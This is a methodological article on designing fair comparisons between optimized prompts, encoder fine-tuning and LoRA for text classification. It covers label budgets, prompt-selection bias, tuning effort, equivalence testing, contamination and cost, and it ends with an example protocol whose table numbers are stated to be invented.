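The researchers compared optimized questions with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same 500 training labels. One fine-tuned an encoder, usually RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large, and the other used LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM. All methods also used validation labels, for a total of 876 to 1,500 labels, which is enough for a small encoder to outperform zero-shot prompting on many benchmarks. The table shows 10 of the 13 configurations. DREsS counts as three configurations because it has three separate scores.

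| Configuration | Jev, prompt only | Jev, optimized questions | Encoder | LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-STANCE A | 60.7 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| SMARTER Implicit Hate | 41.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Re3-Sci (reason for an edit) | 66.7 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| INLI (implied meaning) | 76.8 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| TB-Dense (order of events) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
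| LifeTox | 78.4 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| SciPrompt S2ORC | 52.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| DREsS, content | 22.5 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| DREsS, organization | 35.2 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| DREsS, language | 4.4 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

Over all 13 configurations, the median share of the gap closed was 23% for label-bias correction alone, 72% for optimized questions, 59% for encoders and 97% for LoRA. The 95% interval for optimized questions runs from 41% to 97%, so the medians are weak evidence that optimized questions close more of the gap than encoders. Excluding TB-Dense, where encoder training was unstable, the two were equivalent to within 2 points on average. LoRA had a clearer advantage, averaging 3.7 points more than optimized questions, and was significantly ahead on 6 configurations and behind on none.

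The LoRA results come from one training run per configuration, because three would have exceeded the researchers' computing budget. The best version was often the one saved at the end of training, so longer training might have helped. One LoRA run took about an hour on a high-end GPU, while a search for better questions cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes, not counting the work of developing the search.

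Šuppa and Kopčan looked at test scores while refining the search over several rounds on eight of the configurations, which may have inflated the final optimized-question scores. They then ran the finished search on five other configurations, selected by a fixed rule. The median share was again 72%, with a range of 33% to 106%. This is reassuring, but five configurations with such varied results can't rule out a moderate bias.

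On the eight development configurations, standard GEPA, which changed only the text of the question, closed a median of 35% of the gap. The share rose to 66% when the researchers gave GEPA demonstrations and had it apply a label-bias correction before scoring each prompt. Their own search closed 72%, but the difference between 66% and 72% was within chance. Most of their search's advantage over standard GEPA therefore comes from using labelled examples for purposes other than rewriting instructions.

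### The DREsS essay scores

DREsS contains essays by students of English as a foreign language. Instructors scored each essay from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on content, organization and language. The metric is quadratic weighted kappa (×100), so Jev's language score of 4.4 was close to chance.

Much of this was because Jev used the score levels differently from the instructors, although it ranked the essays with some success. When the researchers used training data only to choose new cutoffs between the levels, the same question scored 35.6 on language. Optimized questions raised the score to 57.0, close to the published 58.9.

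The encoders did better than optimized questions on all three scores, though not significantly. With only 500 training labels, they also scored higher than the published method on content and language, but this is probably not a real improvement. The original split of the essays wasn't available, so Šuppa and Kopčan had to create their own, and the two methods were scored on different test essays. The same caution applies to the other cases where methods trained on the 500 labels beat published ones. In all of them except LoRA on SciPrompt S2ORC, the researchers had rebuilt the test set or its inputs.

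Treating the three DREsS scores as separate configurations also counts the same 401 essays three times. Without these configurations, the medians change little, to 69% for optimized questions, 53% for encoders and 96% for LoRA.

### Questions and fine-tuning on the same model

LoRA's lead over Jev could come from Qwen3.8-27B being a better model rather than from fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers also had Qwen3.8-27B answer Jev's optimized questions, using option scoring and a newly fitted logistic regression. This compares two ways of using the same labels with one model. LoRA scored higher on all 13 configurations, by a median of 4.6 points, and significantly higher on 8.

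The comparison somewhat favours LoRA, because the search optimized its questions for Jev, and questions optimized for Qwen3.8-27B might have worked better. Still, the optimized questions closed 65% of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B's prompt-only score and the published result. A few hundred labels can therefore provide much of their benefit without any change to the LLM's weights, but they usually help more when used to change the weights.

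## How to design a fair comparison

Šuppa and Kopčan compare LoRA with optimized questions twice. The first comparison, between LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B and questions put to Jev, shows a buyer which of the two systems scores higher. The second uses Qwen3.8-27B for both methods and shows what changing the weights adds. Neither shows how well Qwen3.8-27B could do if someone tried every available method. A researcher should decide what to hold equal across methods based on which of these three things the experiment is meant to measure.

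| | Which adaptation suits a given model? | Which system should a user deploy? | What can a model do at best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The same in every arm | Each system's own | The model in question |
| Task information | The same definitions and rules | Everything the user has | Everything available |
| Label budget | The same total, including labels for choosing settings | The labels the user has or can buy | As many as help, apart from the test set |
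| Tuning effort | The same, by a stated measure | What the user can afford | Until more effort stops helping |
| Decision rule | The same where possible | The one the user would run | The best one, chosen on separate data |
| Inference cost | Reported | Within the user's limit | Reported, without a limit |

Giving two models the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the prompt's format may suit one of them better. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared Tev1-4B, an open decision model, with Qwen3.5-4B, the model it was fine-tuned from. In Tev1's own prompt format, Tev1 led by 10.0 points of macro-F1 on financial sentiment. In generic formats, Qwen3.5-4B scored 9.6 points higher than it had in Tev1's format, and Tev1's lead disappeared. A fairer comparison gives each model the same definitions, rules and examples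 in the format that suits it.

Giving both methods the same number of labels can also make their inference compute unequal. With 500 labels, a prompted model may have to process 500 demonstrations along with every text, while a fine-tuned model processes only the text and a short instruction. Shortening the prompt to equalize compute would leave some labels unused. Researchers studying adaptation should keep the labels equal and report the compute, while users choosing a system should set a compute limit and make the best use of the labels for each system within it.

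### Labels hidden in the choice of a prompt

A method can use far more labels than its name suggests. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers had used large validation sets to choose the prompts and training settings behind many "few-shot" results. They asked how well few-shot methods work when the few examples are the only labels available.

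"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 fact-recall tasks with about 12 candidate prompts each. It used five labelled examples to choose a prompt by cross-validation. The model predicts each example with the other four as demonstrations, and the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability is selected. The selected prompts were only slightly better than prompts picked at random, and 5 to 7 points worse than the prompts that did best on the test examples. Results were similar on three classification benchmarks. With the largest GPT-3 on CB, cross-validation had about a 20% chance of picking a prompt 15 points worse than the average one.

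Fine-tuning had the same problem. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes an encoder on 32 examples per task, had a published average of 77.3 on the eight SuperGLUE benchmark tasks. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings by cross-validation within the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0. That is below the published averages of two earlier methods it had seemed to beat (74.1 and 76.8), though those methods may also have benefited from labels beyond the 32 examples.

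These figures probably overstate the losses somewhat, because the "best" prompts and settings were chosen for having the highest scores on the evaluation data, and some of them scored well by luck. Schick and Schütze replied to this conclusion in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, which found that PET, one of the two earlier methods, does well without a validation set if users configure it correctly.

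Every label that influences a prompt, a setting or a decision rule should count toward the label budget, as Perez and colleagues proposed. A prompt tuned on 500 labels should therefore be compared with a model fine-tuned on 500 labels. Applying this rule can change results. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with a memory-saving version of LoRA and found that it overtook Jev with at most 2,500 labels on all five of their datasets. On CLINC150 the lead was marginal, and it disappeared when they also used only labels within the budget to choose the model version.

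### The best of 20 equal prompts

Choosing a prompt by its score also inflates that score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on its own random set of 500 texts. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt should score about 80 + 1.87 × 1.79 = 83.3%, even though its expected score on new texts is 80%.

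In practice researchers test all the prompts on the same texts. An unusually easy set then raises every score together and doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the texts that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong matter. If any two prompts differ in this way on a share *q* of *n* texts, the expected bias of the best of *K* equally good prompts is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

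where κ is the expected highest value of *K* standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.87 for 20). With *q* at 10% and 500 texts, the bias is 1.9 points instead of 3.3. With 16 texts it would be more than 10 points. If some prompts really are better, the winner owes part of its lead to merit and the bias shrinks further.

Automatic prompt optimizers often use small validation sets. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect on Banking77 and a 50-class version of TREC by scoring the chosen prompts on 600 texts that the search never used. The table shows the gain over the starting prompt when GEPA optimized prompts for Qwen3.5-4B with 16 validation texts.

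| Benchmark | Gain on the validation texts | Gain on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 50 classes | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |

With 256 validation texts, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. With 16 texts, MIPROv2 returned prompts for Banking77 that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. These figures show that an optimizer's validation scores are nearly useless as a measure of improvement when they come from a handful of texts. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

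The bias is modest for larger sets. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they repeatedly chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the result was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winning prompt's own score. This is a better estimate of the bias than the gap between the winner's score and their reference value, which was 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. The reference value gives all the shortlisted prompts almost equal weight, so much of that gap is the difference between the best prompt and an average one.

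A fair comparison uses separate labelled texts to choose a prompt and to measure its performance. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend using 10–20% of the labels to explore prompts freely, 40–60% to choose among a fixed list, and 20–30% for one final evaluation. They also recommend logging every prompt, including the rejected ones. Separate data keep prompt selection from biasing the final score, but they don't make the selection reliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ranking of a fixed set of prompts changes substantially between small samples of texts.

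### How much tuning each method received

Two methods given the same labels can still be compared unfairly if one is tuned more than the other. A researcher may spend weeks on a new method but run the baseline once with default settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) showed that which method performs better can depend on the amount of tuning. It tested logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on five-class film-review sentiment, with 50 random settings for each. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. With fewer than ten trials, however, logistic regression had the better expected result.

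They therefore proposed reporting expected validation performance, the average best score after *n* random trials:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right)$$

Suppose three trials scored 70, 80 and 90. The formula gives an expected best score of 80 for one trial and 84.4 for two. It assumes that settings are drawn with replacement, so the same setting can be picked twice, which lowers the estimate. Averaging the best score over all pairs of different settings gives 86.7. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original formula is biased and derived an unbiased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They found that two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, probably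 because they vary less. A curve from either formula is far more useful to a reader than a single best score.

Unequal search effort makes a comparison ambiguous only when the method with the larger search wins. If the other method wins, a larger search could only have increased its lead. The number of trials is also an imperfect measure of effort, since ten trials may cover most of the useful settings of one method and very few of another's. Dodge and colleagues doubted that any simple rule could make a comparison fair, and asked researchers to publish their search ranges, number of trials and validation scores. Of the 50 conference papers from 2018 that they checked, only 10% reported the number of trials.

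Reporting in research on LoRA variants had not improved much by 2026. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of each other. Some variants needed a rate ten times lower than others, so a fixed rate could have made almost any of them look best. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports that the variants' gains often disappear after a full search. Lee and colleagues tested reasoning, coding and instruction following, but copying a learning rate from another paper is just as risky in text classification.

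### Repeated runs and failed runs

A single score depends on the random seed, the labelled examples and the prompt format. Repeating a run with new seeds but the same 500 examples measures only the effect of the seed. Researchers who want to know how well a method works for someone with 500 labels should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for settings, with new sets of 500. If they want to know how it works with one particular set, they should keep that set and vary the seed. A standard deviation is hard to interpret unless the paper states what varied between runs.

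The results table should also include failed runs, although Yousefiramandi and Cooney's patent study left them out of its averages. Researchers should define failure before training starts, for example as training accuracy below a fixed level. If users can detect a failure and start again, the relevant figures are the average score of successful runs and the extra compute needed for restarts. For example, if three in four runs fail, a user needs four runs on average to get a successful one.

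### No significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose two methods differ by 0.5 points on 500 texts, and on 15% of the texts exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15 / 500), or 1.7 points, so the difference is far from significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 3.4 points, so the test doesn't rule out a 3-point advantage, which might matter a great deal.

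To show that the methods are equivalent, a researcher needs an equivalence test. In the usual version, the methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points, the 500 texts are too few. With 3,080 texts and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.7 to 1.7 points, and the methods would pass. The researcher has to set the margin in advance, based on what difference would change a decision, because it is easy to pick a margin that fits the data afterwards.

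### Contaminated tests and wrong labels

A model's pretraining data may include a public test set. If both arms use the same model, this contamination raises both scores and usually narrows the gap, because fine-tuning adds less when the model has already memorized the labels. Contamination can also reverse the ranking if the arms use different models.

Outsiders can rarely prove contamination. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth among 11 models when they changed the answer symbols or the scoring method, while other models of its size hardly moved. Yi-6B may have learned the benchmark's usual layout, but its training data aren't public. Overlap between public datasets is easier to check. Iqbal and colleagues found that Tev1-4B's apparent gain on HWU64, a set of requests to a voice assistant, was no longer clear once they removed test texts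 that also appear in another public dataset. The strongest protection is a test set of texts written after the models' training data ends and labelled under the original guidelines.

Errors in the test labels limit measured accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%. Random errors also shrink the differences between methods. Systematic errors are worse because they usually occur in the training set too, so a fine-tuned model can learn to reproduce them and beat a prompted model that classifies the texts correctly. Fine-tuned models benefit from annotation conventions in the same way.

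A comparison of two methods requires annotators to recheck only the texts on which the predictions differ, which avoids the expense of relabelling the whole test set. When both methods predict the same class for a text, that text adds nothing to the difference between them, whatever its true label. On a test set of 3,080 texts with 12% disagreement, annotators would recheck about 370. They should use the original guidelines and not know which method made which prediction.

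### Accuracy, price and speed

Someone choosing a system may prefer a lower bill to an extra point of accuracy. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of three benchmarks, the table shows the most accurate encoder and each LLM's most accurate prompt. The AG News costs are calculated from the study's token counts, latencies and prices.

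| Benchmark | System | Macro-F1 | Median time per text | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 94.8 | 0.62 s | $33 |
| IMDB | GPT-4o, few-shot | 96.2 | 0.39 s | $1,538 |
| IMDB | Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 96.5 | 1.31 s | $2,120 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 94.4 | 0.15 s | $8 |
| SST-2 | GPT-4o, few-shot | 90.5 | 0.33 s | $387 |
| SST-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 94.4 | 1.11 s | $600 |
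| AG News | RoBERTa | 94.6 | 0.19 s | about $10 |
| AG News | GPT-4o, few-shot | 89.7 | 0.33 s | about $900 |
| AG News | Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 91.4 | 1.43 s | about $440 |

The encoders were much cheaper in every case but not always faster. On IMDB's long reviews, GPT-4o had a lower median latency than BERT and RoBERTa, which ran on CPUs rather than GPUs. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the encoders' latency was one to two orders of magnitude lower.

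The costs exclude labeling. The encoders used 25,000 training and 12,500 validation labels for IMDB, which would cost $3,750 at an assumed 10 cents each. GPT-4o scored 96.1 on IMDB with a zero-shot prompt, at $843 per million reviews. RoBERTa costs $810 less per million, so the savings would cover the labels after about 4.6 million reviews. The encoder costs also assume that the server is always busy. If it is idle half the time, the cost per text doubles.

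API prices vary widely too. An IMDB review with the zero-shot prompt was about 333 tokens, so at Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens, a million reviews would cost about $14, less than with RoBERTa. The study is good evidence for using an encoder when the labels already exist and the alternative is a general-purpose LLM. It can't show which method makes better use of labels, because the encoders had full training sets and the LLMs had one untuned prompt template.

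### Safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as picking out which of several toxin recipes would work. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a capable model can also score low if the elicitation method is weak. Sclar and colleagues' test of LLaMA-2-7B showed that option scoring can put a model far below chance on a task it can do.

These evaluations should therefore aim for the model's best performance rather than equal effort. Evaluators should try demonstrations, reasoning, several decision rules and fine-tuning, choose the best combination on one set of items, and score it on another. Even that score suggests only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried method might do better. Evaluators should report how much effort went into the search and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. They should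 also count refusals separately, since a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability.

Another problem is that fine-tuning may teach the model an ability it didn't have. This makes a large difference to the risk if people can only prompt the model, but little difference if its weights are public, because anyone with the same data can fine-tune it too.

### Separating prior ability from new learning

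A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of training labels, gives some evidence of whether fine-tuning taught a model something new. If the score jumps after 20 labels and then levels off, fine-tuning probably helped the model use an ability it already had. A long, steady rise suggests that the model is learning the task or the annotators' rules. Iqbal and colleagues found both patterns in the number of labels needed to overtake Jev. DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64.

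A benchmark with many classes allows a more direct test. With 77 classes, for example, 50 labeled examples leave at least 27 classes with none. If training on those 50 examples raises accuracy on the classes without examples, it must have improved something more general, such as the model's use of the label names.

Another control is to train the model on the same texts with the labels shuffled at random. The shuffled data still contains the answer format, the label names and the frequency of each class, but no information about which text belongs to which class. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% with shuffled labels and to 85% with real ones, at least 15 of the 25 points gained with real labels did not require correct labels. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffled labels also train the model to ignore the text, and long training can destroy an ability it had at the start.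 The control therefore works best with few passes through the data.

### A protocol for 77 classes and 500 labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether prompting or LoRA makes better use of 500 labels on a benchmark of 77 customer intents. The test set has 3,080 texts, 40 per class. Both methods use the same open decoder. A zero-shot prompt and LoRA trained on shuffled labels serve as controls. The comparison also includes an encoder with a classification head, for readers who are choosing a system.

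1. **Write the plan.** It names accuracy as the main metric, 2 points as the equivalence margin, and the definition of a failed run. It also fixes the decision rule: the software lets the decoders generate only valid labels.
2. **Draw the labels.** The 500 labelled texts include six or seven from each class. One hundred are for exploration, and the other 400 form four groups of 100.
3. **Explore.** An LLM studies the decoder's errors on the 100 exploration texts and writes five versions of the instruction, with definitions of all 77 labels. LoRA trains with the first version, so both main arms have the same definitions. A person shouldn't do this step, because they would remember the errors when the procedure starts again with new labels.
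4. **Search.** Each arm that learns from real labels gets 20 settings. For prompting, these are the five instructions, two formats, and either all available demonstrations in shuffled order or the 50 most similar to the text. For LoRA, they are five learning rates, two ranks and two numbers of passes. The encoder gets 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The researcher scores every setting on each group of 100, using the other 400 labels as demonstrations or training data.
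5. **Choose and retrain.** The setting with the highest average over the four groups wins. The final version uses all 500 labels. The shuffled-label control copies LoRA's winning setting.
6. **Repeat.** The researcher goes through steps 2 to 5 with four more draws of 500 labels. Reusing the first draw's settings would save most of the computing time, but each later run would then have benefited from 1,000 labels.
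7. **Test once.** When all the versions are final, each classifies the test set once. Nobody changes anything afterwards, and any later experiment appears in the paper as exploratory.

The table to report could look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Arm | Labels | Settings tried per draw | Score used for choosing | Test accuracy (standard deviation over draws) | Failed final runs | Cost per million texts | Median time per text |
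|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0 | 1 | none | 74.0 | none | $60 | 0.3 s |
| Prompt with demonstrations | 500 | 20 | 90.2 | 88.6 (1.1) | none | $450 | 1.1 s |
| LoRA | 500 | 20 | 91.0 | 89.5 (0.8) | 1 of 6 | $60 | 0.3 s |
| LoRA, shuffled labels | 500 | 0 | none | 76.5 (1.9) | none | $60 | 0.3 s |
| Encoder with a head | 500 | 20 | 85.5 | 84.1 (1.6) | 2 of 7 | $8 | 0.1 s |

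The scores used to choose settings are higher than the test scores, as expected from selection bias. For 20 equally good settings that differ on 10% of 400 texts, the formula for this bias gives about 2 points. The shuffled-label arm suggests that only a small part of LoRA's 15.5-point gain over the zero-shot prompt came from format and label names.

Suppose LoRA's lead over prompting in the five draws was 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.1 points, an average of 0.9. The 95% interval, −0.2 to 2.0, includes zero, so the lead is not significant. The 90% interval, 0.0 to 1.8, lies inside the 2-point margin, so the two methods are equivalent on these test texts by the plan's standard. Resampling the texts as well as the draws would widen the interval, perhaps past the margin, and the paper should report that result too. If the equivalence holds, LoRA is the better choice for a user with many texts to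 classify, because it costs less than a seventh as much per text.
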